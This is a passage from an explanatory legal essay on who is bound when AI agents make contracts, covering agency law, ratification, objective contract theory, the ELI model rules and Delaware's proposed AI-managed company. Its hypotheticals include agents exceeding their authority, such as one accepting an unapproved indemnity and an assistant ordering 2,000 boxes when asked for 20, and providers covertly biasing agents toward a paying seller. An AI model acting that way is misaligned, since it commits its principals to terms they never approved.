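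Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Some commentators attribute those words to the airline, but they are the tribunal's. The tribunal called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

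The reasoning fits the tool theory, but the airline's argument would also have failed under agency law, just as it would have if Moffatt had been chatting with an employee. A principal is responsible for what its agents tell customers within their apparent authority, and an airline that puts a chatbot on its own site to answer questions gives customers good reason to trust the answers.

The decision is weaker evidence about contracts, because Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information on which someone reasonably relies). The tribunal did not decide that the chatbot had changed the terms of the fare. It found Moffatt's reliance reasonable because customers need not check one part of a website against another. A court might expect more care from the packaging firm, because it is a business dealing with another business's software.

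### The provider's influence, and the limits of punishment

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that the companies that design, build and market AI agents have a persistent and partly hidden influence on what the agents do, even when the agents are supposedly acting for users. Lee calls these companies shadow principals, and objects that lawyers on both sides tend to picture only one company behind each agent. *AI Agents are not ready* extends the point to the companies that train and host the models, and concludes that agency law's two-party structure does not fit. In variant (b), the buyer's agent might have accepted the indemnity because the provider had trained its model to be agreeable, or had given it standing instructions not to hold up a purchase. The mail-order company would not have chosen the training or the instructions, and might never learn of them.

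Under agency law's rules against divided loyalty, a human agent may not support the other side in the principal's own transaction, and normally cannot act for both sides without their consent. If one provider supplied the models for both agents in the box sale, a similar conflict would arise, but the provider is neither principal nor agent under the existing definitions. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Lee would keep agency law and rework its duties, including loyalty, to take account of developers.

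Stern and Greenwood suggest a simpler alternative, that a court treat the provider as the customer's agent. The provider is a legal person with money, so this removes DeMott's objection and gives the packaging firm someone to sue. The court would judge the extent of the provider's apparent authority from the provider's representations and disclaimers and from industry standards. However, under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent must agree to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and a provider that sells one service to thousands of businesses is unlikely to agree to that.

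Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to managing software with incentives and penalties designed for people. Kolt explains that these would not work because an AI agent does not, by default, value money or personal freedom, and because it often fails from lack of competence, which penalties do not cure. Developers could give the agent resources of its own to lose, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. Human supervision is a poor substitute, because agents can work at a speed and scale that people cannot follow.

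Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, instead use agency law to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to engineering for ways to do both. They rely heavily on the API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another and which accepts only the kinds of request its designers chose to allow. The mail-order company could require its agent to order through an interface with fields for product, quantity, price and delivery date. There would be no field for an indemnity, and any deal with extra terms would wait for a person. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train models to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, which they say current practice neglects.

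The interface would stop the indemnity before it caused any harm, which no penalty could do. But it works by removing the agent's discretion, so it cannot help a company that wants its agent to bargain over legal terms. The objection about penalties also does not count against using authority to decide who is bound, because the rules of authority divide losses between the mail-order company and the packaging firm, and both care about money.

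### Ratification after 12,000 purchases

Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and David Hoffman, a contracts scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, have described how a company's later conduct might bind it to terms its AI agent accepted. In their example, a company gives a procurement agent broad authority, and over one weekend the agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers. A configuration error causes it to accept an indemnity in the suppliers' favour. On Monday, staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* summarises the law as holding that a company that knowingly keeps the benefits ratifies even terms it never saw. If the company pleads that it did not know, the suppliers can allege that it deliberately avoided finding out (wilful blindness).

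The company has a better defence than this suggests. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the acts, made with full knowledge of all relevant events. In *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, Harris draws a somewhat wider rule from fifteen Supreme Court cases. A principal can also ratify by trying to take advantage of the act or by waiting too long to object, but must still know the material facts. Desai and Riedl mention a clear example of ratification, in which a firm's software quoted the wrong prices and its chief executive chose to honour them.

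On Monday morning, nobody at the procuring company knows about the indemnity, so paying the invoices does not ratify the contract unless somebody had reason to look and chose not to. Once a supplier makes a claim under the clause, the company knows about it, and keeping goods it could return, or delaying, then counts toward ratification. The company cannot keep the goods and reject the clause, because ratification covers the whole transaction.

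It also matters who made the configuration error. If the company's own staff set the agent to accept suppliers' terms, the agent arguably had actual authority, and its acceptance would not need to be ratified. If a software vendor's faulty update caused the error, the suppliers must show apparent authority or ratification to enforce the clause.

Ratification has no obvious place in the tool theory. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* reports a case about an unlawful text-message advertisement in which the court held that a company could not ratify the act of someone who was not its agent. If a program can never be an agent, there is no agent's act to ratify. But the suppliers would not need ratification, because each of the 12,000 acceptances would have been the company's own act as soon as the program sent it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce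 Is Coming* (2026) summarises an interview in which McCormack and Hoffman discussed possible class actions over errors that agents repeat across thousands or millions of deals. A company facing one would much prefer to argue about ratification, because it could then dispute what it knew on Monday.

### The indemnity under each view

The two views agree on variant (b) if indemnities are usual in the packaging trade. The views diverge as the clause becomes less usual and the seller has more reason to doubt the agent's power.

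| Facts of variant (b) | If agency law governs | If the AI agent is a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The clause is usual in the trade | It binds the mail-order company, because accepting it was incidental to buying boxes | It binds the company |
| The clause is unusual, and the seller saw no limit on the agent | It binds the company only if the packaging firm can show apparent authority | It binds the company unless contract law removes it |
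| The seller could have seen a published limit | It does not bind the company | The acceptance is the company's act, and the company needs a defence |
| The company learns of the clause and keeps the boxes | It ratifies the whole deal, clause included | Nothing changes, because the acceptance was already the company's |

If the mail-order company has published the limit, it may well have a defence on the tool theory too. Under the objective theory, a seller who has read that the legal department must approve such clauses cannot reasonably take the agent's "accepted" as the company's agreement. The burden of proof still differs. Under agency law the packaging firm must normally show that the agent had authority, whereas on the tool theory the mail-order company must give a reason why its own acceptance does not count.

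The two views differ most when the clause is unusual and the seller has seen no limit on the agent's authority. The mail-order company gave its agent an account and a means of payment, which suggest a power to buy rather than to take on legal risk. Trade practice helps to show what a human purchasing clerk may usually sign. No such practice exists yet for AI agents, though signed mandates (digital records of what a deployer allowed) could take its place.

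Apparent authority also requires that someone believed the agent had authority. Nobody at the packaging firm thought about the other agent's powers, and if the firm's own agent is merely a tool, it has no beliefs that count in law. If courts applied the doctrine literally, it would never operate between two AI agents, and sellers could rely only on the buying agent's actual authority, whose limits they cannot see. A court could avoid this by asking what a reasonable seller in the firm's position would have believed.

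The remedy may matter more to the mail-order company than who wins. If its agent exceeded its authority, the deal as a whole usually does not bind the company, which can send the boxes back but cannot insist on having them without the clause. On the tool theory, if the seller's agent added the indemnity when confirming the order, sales law may remove the clause and leave the sale intact. A company about to run out of boxes would be better off under the tool theory, although agency law seems more favorable to deployers.

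## The view that two models cannot assent

Agency law and the tool theory both assume that the messages between two AI agents amount to an agreement, which the law can then assign to the two companies. Toomey (2026) rejects this assumption in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*. In Toomey's example, one language model offers another 1,000 widgets for $1,000, and the second replies, "You got a deal!"

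Toomey assumes that the models are zombies in the philosophical sense, meaning that they behave like people but have no inner experience. Anyone who read their exchange would conclude that they had agreed. Under the strict form of the objective theory, only outward appearance counts, so the exchange is a contract and a court should enforce it. Toomey finds that result absurd and uses it to argue against the strict theory.

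### Holmes's dictum and Zehmer's farm

The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the strict form its best-known statement in 1897. *The Path of the Law* argues that a contract depends on two matching sets of external signs, not on "the agreement of two minds in one intention". In its example, a written contract to deliver a lecture mentions no date. One party thinks it means within a week, and the other thinks it means whenever the lecturer is ready. A court reads it as "within a reasonable time", and that reading binds both parties, although neither had it in mind.

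The example is narrower than the dictum. Both people knew they had made a contract for a lecture, and the court supplied only the date, so the example does not show that a contract can exist when nobody on either side knows about it.

*Lucy v. Zehmer* also gives the strict theory less support than its language suggests. The Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia wrote that "the mental assent of the parties is not requisite" and disregarded Zehmer's private thoughts, but it did consider Lucy's. It found that Lucy actually believed the sale was serious and had good reason to. The day after the signing, Lucy arranged for a brother to put up half the money, and the day after that hired a lawyer to examine the title. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, concludes that the objective theory always had a subjective limit, which stops people from suing on promises they did not take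 seriously themselves.

### Whether the words mean anything

Toomey's argument begins with the philosophy of language. On one view, a sentence means whatever the speaker is trying to communicate, so a language model's "You got a deal!" means nothing, because the model isn't trying to communicate anything. On a more popular view, a well-formed sentence has a literal meaning whoever produces it. But as Hoffman summarises the argument, both sides agree that words are an act of communication only if someone intends something by them. If clouds happened to form an English sentence, nobody would be telling us anything. Offers and acceptances are acts of communication, so on either view the two models have made neither.

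The cloud comparison works for two models that exchange text for no purpose, but it fits the box sale poorly because the packaging firm set up its agent to quote prices to buyers. If a fault makes a shop's electronic shelf label show the wrong price, customers do not think the label is meaningless, because the shop intended to display prices, even if not that one. The meaning argument therefore counts against the box sale only if the intention has to match the particular message. Toomey says only that it is "not clear" whether such language means anything, or anything people care about.

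### Whether there is a reason to enforce them

Toomey sees no reason for a court to enforce the models' words, even if they have a literal meaning. The usual justifications for enforcing contracts include respecting people's autonomy, meaning their power to commit themselves, and protecting those who relied on a promise. Toomey argues that all such justifications ultimately refer to the mental states of persons. A model has no autonomy to respect and is not disappointed by a broken promise.

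Not every theorist would accept that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* lists at least five prominent accounts, including one on which contract law promotes efficient investment and exchange. *Contract as Exchange* objects that theories centred on mental and verbal acts fit badly with modern contracting, which is often anonymous, takes place on a mass scale and leaves the terms to the market.

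Toomey could answer that efficiency still depends on what people want, but people can want boxes without knowing about any particular sale. The mail-order company would pay up to $0.50 and the packaging firm would accept as little as $0.40, so both gain from a sale at a price between the two. That is a reason to enforce automated sales in general, but a poor reason to enforce the $0.04 price, which only moves $3,600 from one company to the other.

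The argument also assumes that the models have no mental states. Linarelli (2019), in *Artificial general intelligence and contract*, asked what would happen if a machine with human-like general abilities made promises on its own account. The objective standard began as a way to prove that a contract exists, because courts cannot see into minds. Linarelli thinks that, with such machines, it could become a test of who is capable of contracting. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, the article would require machines to have human-like cognition before the law recognised them as contracting agents. But even if the selling model in the box sale meant its promise, the problem would remain, because the boxes belong to someone else.

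### Solan's rule of evidence

In place of the strict theory, Toomey adopts an account by the law professor Lawrence Solan. In *Contract as Agreement*, Solan (2007) argues that contract law exists to enforce actual agreements, and that appearances matter for two reasons. First, people usually mean what their words ordinarily mean, so those words are good evidence of their intent. Second, it is unfair to let someone make an apparent promise and then back out by claiming a private reservation. Solan calls this second principle formation estoppel. It applies when a reasonable person would take a statement as a promise and the other party actually took it as one.

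To test the strict theory, Solan varied what a reasonable person would infer, what the promisor (the person apparently making the promise) meant, and what the promisee (the person receiving it) understood. These are the most telling combinations:

| Would a reasonable person infer a promise? | Did the promisor mean one? | Did the promisee understand one? | Is the promisor bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
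| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Solan argues that courts follow the table in practice. If only appearances counted, the first four rows would produce contracts and the last would not. Zehmer's case belongs in the second row if the signing was a joke. For the last row, Solan quotes an American judge who wrote that the parties may use the words for one tractor to mean 500 railway cars of watermelons, provided that both mean it. For the fourth row, Solan cites an Oregon judge's remark that even the staunchest objectivist would not hold two people to an apparent agreement if neither thought the other meant to assent.

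The sale at $0.04 seems to belong in the fourth row, since nobody at the packaging firm meant to promise that price and nobody at the mail-order company thought the firm had. But that depends on how specific the intention has to be. The firm wanted to sell boxes and the company wanted to buy some, and if that is enough, the sale looks more like the first row. Solan accepts that courts sometimes enforce terms that neither side had thought about, because the parties at least intended to be bound by the contract as a whole. In the box sale, though, no person knew about the contract as a whole either.

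Solan's account also allows an intermediate remedy. When somebody makes a promise by accident and notices before the other side has relied on it much, Solan thinks damages for the full value of the bargain may be too generous. Suppose the purchasing manager believes the $400 invoice and cancels an order elsewhere at a cost of $200. A court following Solan could make the packaging firm pay the $200 without making it supply the boxes at a tenth of their price.

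### Agreeing in advance to what the software produces

Toomey does not want to undo all automated trade. According to Hoffman, he accepts that algorithms already trade and explains this by incorporation by reference, the device by which a contract adopts terms set out elsewhere. Two people agree to be bound by whatever a program produces, and the court enforces their agreement. This covers the car maker and its components supplier, who agreed beforehand to operate their ordering system. It probably also covers strangers who have joined the same marketplace, if its rules make deals between members' agents binding, because each member knowingly accepted those rules.

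The two companies in the box sale have never dealt with each other and do not share a marketplace. Each was presumably willing to be bound by what its agent agreed to, but willingness on both sides is not enough to form a contract. Solan gives the example of two people who both privately think that a set of golf clubs should change hands for $100. They have no contract, because neither has communicated anything to the other. The mail-order company and the packaging firm communicated only through their agents' exchange. Toomey objects that such an exchange cannot be an agreement, so he needs some human communication outside it.

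Each company could supply a statement that a person wrote and meant. The packaging firm's staff could post a notice promising to honour whatever its sales agent agrees, and the purchasing manager could sign a mandate for the buying agent to send with its first message. The software would only deliver these statements. This would still be weaker than an ordinary agreement, because no person would read the other side's statement before the deal closed. Solan's estoppel requires a promisee who actually understood a promise, and it is uncertain whether a general expectation that sellers will honour their agents' deals would count as that understanding.

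Without a notice or a mandate, a court would have to infer the advance agreement from each company having put its agent to work. The electronic-contract statutes already do something close to this. If courts can always infer that agreement, Toomey's objection never changes the outcome of a real case. If they cannot, some sales between strangers' agents fail, even when the price is right and both companies are happy with the sale.

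Few companies would knowingly agree in advance to accept anything their software produced, and an agreement to accept only output within stated limits raises the question of authority in variant (b) again.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) raises the possibility that the parties' intention "migrates upstream" to the instructions they gave their agents, so that a court would read the prompt as an expression of what the company wanted. The paper does not claim to have solved the problem. In the box sale, the price file and the purchasing manager's ceiling are compatible with a sale at $0.40. That result looks fair, but it would hold the buyer to a price in a file that the seller never showed it. The approach also does not help in variant (c), because neither company told its agent what "five days" meant.

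### Hoffman's three replies

Hoffman largely accepts Toomey's account of the theory and agrees that American law has never relied on appearances alone. They disagree about the deals courts will actually see.

Hoffman first replies that legislatures have already decided the point, since section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows electronic agents to form a contract that no individual reviewed. Toomey calls attributing such a contract to a person a fiction that needs its own justification. Hoffman answers that attribution identifies the person answerable for an automated deal, which is what Solan wanted a rule of evidence to do. Section 14 covers the electronic agents "of the parties", so it does not apply to Toomey's two models, which act for nobody. For agents that act for companies, a judge must follow the statute whatever the merits of the philosophical argument. Toomey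 could still point out that the drafters also thought a contract needs a human intention.

Hoffman's second reply is that most disputes will fall between the two cases Toomey discusses. A deployer will have authorised the agent but not the deal, as with the 12,000 weekend purchases. In another of Hoffman's examples, a consumer's agent accepts a warranty disclaimer that breaks federal disclosure rules. People have real interests in these deals, but no two people agreed on the terms. Toomey can answer that his conclusion concerns only output "entirely disconnected from subjective intent". This protects his argument but doesn't settle the box sale, which is loosely connected to what both companies wanted.

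The third reply concerns incentives. Hoffman expects that if "my agent did it" were a good defence, companies would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim responsibility more widely, as AI providers already do in their terms of use. Solan quotes a similar warning from the contracts scholar Randy Barnett that a party who could escape a deal by proving what it secretly meant would in effect hold an option. It could enforce the deal when it was profitable and withdraw when it was not. The packaging firm could do the same with its agent's deals, because only the firm knows whether any of its staff looked at a given sale.

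Toomey has a partial answer. Even on Toomey's view, formation estoppel would protect a customer like Jake Moffatt, who read the Air Canada chatbot's reply and believed it. A buyer who keeps goods without a contract generally has to pay what they are worth. And companies that wanted reliable deals would have a reason to arrange a human agreement beforehand. But none of this helps the mail-order company before delivery. If the agents had agreed on the correct price and the market price of boxes then rose, the packaging firm could withdraw and sell to somebody else.

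California has already rejected a related excuse in claims for harm. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 statute under which a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot plead that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute might not stop a seller from denying that any contract exists, because that is a different argument.

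### Several objective theories

Cohen argues in *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault* that American contract law uses four objective theories, each dominant in a different set of doctrines, whereas Holmes and Toomey both discuss the objective theory as if it were a single rule. For offer and acceptance, courts look at how one party reasonably understood the other's words and conduct. For defences such as unilateral mistake, they consider all the evidence of intention except the parties' own testimony. Where a written document governs, they treat the writing as the best evidence. For matters such as trade usage and standardised terms, they apply an outside standard of what is normal.

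Toomey's objection is most damaging to the rule for offer and acceptance, because that rule depends on what the other party understood. The remaining rules can operate without a mind at the moment of the deal. In variant (b), a court could rely on the written terms. Cohen explains that this approach faults a party that fails to read the other's document, and a company that sends a program to accept terms no employee will see is such a party. The file listing boxes at $0.40 could support a defence of mistake about the price, because it is evidence that does not depend on anyone's testimony.

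Cohen's account of fault might even help courts decide whether a contract was formed. Under the rule for offer and acceptance, courts compare the conduct of the party who gave a misleading impression with the other party's response to it. A judge could compare the two companies this way. The packaging firm released a sales agent that could misquote its prices, and the mail-order company sent a buying agent that did not question a price far below the usual one. This would extend the rule, however, because the comparison normally involves a person who was misled.

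Variant (c) would depend on the outside standard, here the usage of the packaging trade. Hoffman doubts that such a standard will always exist for deals between AI agents. He compares them with *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, the English case in which a contract named a ship called *Peerless* and two ships had that name. Law teachers treat the case as a curiosity, but Hoffman thinks disputes like it could become ordinary when two agents close a single deal overnight with no earlier dealings or trade practice to clarify their words.

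## The view that new rules are needed

If the packaging trade has no settled meaning for "within five days", a judge has to choose one after the boxes have failed to arrive. Some lawyers would rather settle such questions before the agents trade, but they disagree about who should do it. The European Law Institute, a non-profit body that recommends legal reforms, has drafted rules for legislatures to enact. Officials in Delaware want to create a type of company managed by an AI agent. McCormack and Hoffman want businesses to build common standards before disputes reach the courts.

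### Model rules for a consumer's assistant

The European Law Institute's fellows adopted the Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts on 15 April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The 25 articles cover the design of assistants, the contract under which a company supplies one, the contracts consumers make through it, and the supplier's liability to third parties. A digital assistant is an AI-driven application for consumer transactions, which includes an AI agent that shops for a household.

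Suppose a consumer asks such an assistant for 20 moving boxes, and it orders 2,000. An assistant's acts ordinarily count as the consumer's own. But according to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 22 limits that attribution when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations, which protects the consumer if the assistant malfunctions or oversteps its task. An order for a hundred times the requested quantity should qualify, and the seller would then have no contract with the consumer.

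UNCITRAL's Model Law leads to the opposite result, because a party cannot escape attribution merely by showing that the outcome was unexpected. The European Law Institute started closer to that position. Its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) attributed an automated system's decision to its operator.

Article 22 fills a gap in the electronic-contract statutes, which have no test for whether an order is the user's responsibility or a malfunction. Agency law does have a test, whether the agent had authority, but only for those who accept that a program can be an agent. The institute treats assistants as tools but still limits when their actions are attributed to the user. At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University questioned whether this approach differs from agency theory, since the rules give the tool some features of an agent.

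Tang also worried about fairness to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. The box seller cannot see that the consumer asked for only 20. If a court judges expectations from the consumer's point of view, the seller may have packed 2,000 boxes without a buyer. If it judges them from the seller's, the exception comes close to apparent authority, and a consumer whose order looked normal would have to pay.

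Existing law deals with part of this problem. Consumers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so the mover could return the boxes no matter whose act the order was. But the right has exceptions, such as hotel bookings for a fixed date, and the consumer often pays for the return. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, told the webinar that the rules contribute to legal certainty but that some of their obligations might be rigid enough to hold back innovation.

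Other articles aim to prevent bad orders. Under article 6, the supplier must design the assistant either to ask the consumer before it buys or to buy unless the consumer objects, or else let consumers opt out entirely. Asking first also removes Toomey's objection on the buyer's side, because a person has then agreed to the particular deal. However, the assistant can then no longer buy anything alone.

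Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest and with the supplier's duty to warn users about trading partners it knows to be problematic. *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law* (Twigg-Flesner, 2023), an earlier work by one of the drafters, discusses protecting assistants from manipulation and making suppliers disclose the settings they choose in advance. These duties address the hidden influence that worries Lee. A supplier that earns commission from one box seller could set its assistant to prefer that seller, and neither the sales contract nor the law of authority would reveal the preference. Defenders of existing law have a weaker answer to this problem. General bans on misleading consumers may catch the worst cases, but the rules on contract formation decide who is bound and do not govern what a software company builds.

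None of these articles applies to the box sale, in which both sides are businesses. The European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on standard clauses for such deals and plans to finish them in March 2027. Its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* presents the clauses as a way to turn the Model Law and the Model Rules into wording that companies can use. Two regular trading partners could put the clauses in a framework agreement, and a marketplace could put them in the terms that all its users accept.

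This could work without legislation, because ordinary contract law would usually respect an attribution procedure that the parties had agreed on. Clauses that people signed would also meet Toomey's objection. But they would not help companies with no prior agreement, such as the mail-order company and the packaging firm. If their agents exchanged the standard clauses in their first messages, a court would still have to decide whether the agents' acceptance of those clauses bound anyone.

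### A company with an AI agent as manager

On the views considered so far, people run the companies that the contract binds, but an American limited liability company (LLC) might not need people to run it. Its owners, called members, are not personally liable for its debts, and a private operating agreement governs how it makes decisions. John Nay, who wrote *The Phantom Agent* with Gervais, argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that the law of several states does not clearly forbid an AI agent from running a company alone. Nay repeated the point in a 2026 commentary for *Fortune*, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, written with Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez.

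Patibanda-Sanchez had earlier told the state's AI commission that an agent probably could not start an LLC, because Delaware's rules contain various "human touches", as Government Technology reported. The two positions are compatible, because a person could form the company and then leave an agent to run it. ClawBank, which sells legal and financial services for AI agents, reports that software can now both form and run a company. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, ClawBank's agent Manfred formed a US company, obtained a tax number for it and held an insured bank account.

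In June 2026 ClawBank and Shodai, a company that turns agreements into software, announced a contract between two incorporated AI agents. By the companies' account, ClawBank's founder gave the agents the single goal of finding another legal entity and buying or selling something. The agents chose to trade a logo. They negotiated the scope, price, deadline and conditions for accepting the work, and settled on a single milestone. They signed through an ordinary e-signature service and linked the document to a program on Shodai's system. The companies call the result a Ricardian contract, a 1990s idea for a single agreement that works as both legal prose and code.

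The companies were promoting their own products, and a logo with one milestone is a very simple deal. Still, if their account is accurate, two companies made a contract under existing law with hardly any human involvement. Incorporation settles who the parties are, because each company can own property and owe money. But Toomey's objection is harder to answer here, because people at the mail-order company at least wanted boxes, whereas the people behind these agents had asked only for a trade of some kind.

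A bigger practical problem is that the buyer may be unable to pay. Suppose the packaging firm sells its 10,000 boxes at the correct price, on 30 days' credit, to a company that consists of an AI agent and a bank account holding $500. If the company doesn't pay, the firm can sue and win, but it will collect at most $500 of the $4,000, because the people who set up the company are not liable for its debts. If they had deployed the agent in their own names, they would have owed the full price. Sellers already run this risk with any LLC, and they manage it by checking credit or asking for payment in advance. But an AI agent could run up debts with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend, and the suppliers' own agents might not check its credit.

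Delaware's proposal tries to deal with this. A subcommittee of the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) began work on a framework for testing AI agents in corporate governance, which led to a bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). The draft dated 2 June would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which would have an AI agent as manager and exactly one member, and could sue and be sued in its own name.

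AICs could operate only inside a supervised 30-month trial, known as a regulatory sandbox. A committee including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would decide whom to admit. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose its registration number, its owner's protection from liability, the trial's end date and that the state does not endorse it. The draft defines the other party as an entity, a term that excludes individuals, so on a literal reading an AIC could sell boxes to the mail-order company but not to a person moving house.

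Several provisions fill gaps that the older views leave open:

- **Agency.** The draft makes the AI agent a legal agent of the company and counts it as a "person" when it acts as manager. On DeMott's argument, only a legislature can make such a decision.
- **Knowledge and intent.** A court would presume that the agent intended its acts, along with any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could foresee. It would also presume that the agent and the company know whatever the agent has stored or can derive from its training. If an AIC had quoted $0.04, a court would start by assuming that it meant to, although the price file might rebut that. UNCITRAL's Model Law has only its optional article 8 on errors.
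- **Limits on power.** Each AIC must file a public statement of its purpose, and the law would treat outsiders as knowing what is in it. This resembles the mail-order company's published limit on its purchasing agent, except that it would count even if no seller had looked. It might not settle variant (b), because an AIC may do anything "necessary or convenient" to its purpose, and accepting a supplier's terms is convenient for buying boxes.

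The member would have to keep the AIC adequately capitalised. Among other things, the company's assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash. If the minimum is $50,000, a company with $70,000 in cash, no other assets and $15,000 of debts passes this part of the test, because it needs more than $65,000. Possible future liabilities also count, so if its agent then commits it to an indemnity that accountants value at $10,000, the threshold rises to $75,000 and the company fails.

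The member must then put in more money, and creditors can enforce that duty on the company's behalf. This answers the objection about unpaid suppliers better than an ordinary LLC does, but only to the extent that the member can pay, and the member may itself be a Delaware LLC. An applicant must show that it has enough capital, but the draft requires no later check of the member's own funds. The draft does remove a member that goes bankrupt, but by then it is too late to help the supplier.

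While the AIC has enough capital, the draft also blocks the two usual ways of reaching the person behind the agent. A creditor cannot hold the member liable under agency law or by arguing that the company was merely the member's tool. The member is still liable for fraud, for wilful breaches of the law, and for business that it knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. If the company falls short of capital, the creditor can use both arguments again for what the agent does during the shortfall. A member could therefore lose part of its protection if an indemnity that no person had read left the company short of capital.

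The bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive for companies to take part. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the subcommittee, said the reason for the proposal was that nobody is clearly accountable today when agents' transactions go wrong. That is doubtful for most deals. Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot told Moffatt, and under UNCITRAL's article 7, the packaging firm is the seller without any new kind of company. Callahan is right about agents whose deployers nobody can find, but those deployers are unlikely to apply to a state committee for admission.

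Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* argues that courts can handle agents' deals without deciding whether a machine has consciousness, intent or legal personhood. Defenders of existing law can add that an ordinary subsidiary already limits its owner's liability. The AIC adds a compulsory reserve of money, advance warning to the other side and a clear statutory basis for a manager that is not human.

Critics think the state would be offering too much in return. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the shield excessively generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On 26 October 2026 James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that federal legislation might follow. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI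 agents their own legal identity* points out that the case for the plan came from the official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework with the state. The state would also earn fees from each AIC.

The trial is meant to give lawmakers evidence for their decision, but the public may see little of it. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the draft bill exempts records that companies submit to the committee from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill, and Spotlight Delaware expected its introduction in 2027.

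### Standards before the courts decide

In their 2026 paper *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure*, which the American Arbitration Association summarises in *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, McCormack and Hoffman accept that courts can decide these cases with existing law. However, they expect the outcomes to be costly, inconsistent and hard to predict, because judges and regulators will be using doctrines that nobody designed for autonomous agents. They do not expect the market to solve this by itself. Ordinary online shopping became reliable because companies built legal and operational structures around it, and people remained central to consent and enforcement. Agents act much faster and with far fewer people involved, so McCormack and Hoffman want the companies building these systems to design the missing structures deliberately.

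Consumer protection shows the kind of difficulty they have in mind. The federal disclosure rules in Hoffman's warranty example exist so that a buyer can read the terms before paying. If a seller sent the required document only to the buyer's agent, section 15 of the Uniform Act would normally treat it as received. A regulator might object that no consumer had been able to read it. Both positions are reasonable, and courts could easily disagree. A shared standard could require the seller's system to deliver the terms to a person, or at least to an address that a person checks.

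Liability can also pass along a chain of companies. In the weekend of 12,000 purchases, the procuring company's staff, the vendor that wrote the agent software or the provider that hosts the model might have made the configuration error. The sellers will sue the procuring company because it is the party they dealt with. That company may turn to the vendor, whose standard terms may cap its liability at a few months' fees, and the vendor may meet a similar cap in its contract with the provider. The loss then stays with the company that has the weakest contract, which need not be the one that could have prevented the error. Existing law allocates the loss by enforcing these terms. The European Law Institute's chapter on suppliers' liability to third parties would instead give some outsiders a claim against the supplier.

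The best reply comes partly from Hoffman, who told Consumer Finance Monitor that courts have historically adapted old doctrines to new technology one case at a time. Consumer Finance Monitor treated it as an open question whether that will be enough for AI agents. Judges can decide on real facts, while people who write standards early have to guess which problems will matter. But case-by-case adaptation needs cases, and few companies will litigate a $400 order of boxes. The disputes that do reach court may be the unusual ones, such as class actions over repeated errors.

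McCormack and Hoffman's proposal could also benefit McCormack's organisation, which Forkast describes as the world's largest private provider of dispute resolution. The organisation would gain work if companies agreed to settle agents' disputes privately, and it has promoted the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for making legal terms easy for agents to find and verify. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but sellers and software companies are likely to have more influence over private standards than consumers do.

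Private standards would work best for variant (c). Traders have long used the International Chamber of Commerce's Incoterms, a set of definitions for delivery terms such as FOB, and a contract adopts a definition by referring to it. A similar list for AI agents could define "days" as calendar days unless the message states otherwise. The packaging firm would then know that its boxes were due on Tuesday. Variant (b) is harder because companies would have to agree on which clauses an agent may accept, and buyers and sellers want different answers. In consumer sales, a standard could not waive the federal warranty rules, because private parties cannot contract out of mandatory law.

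## How AI agents behave when they bargain with each other

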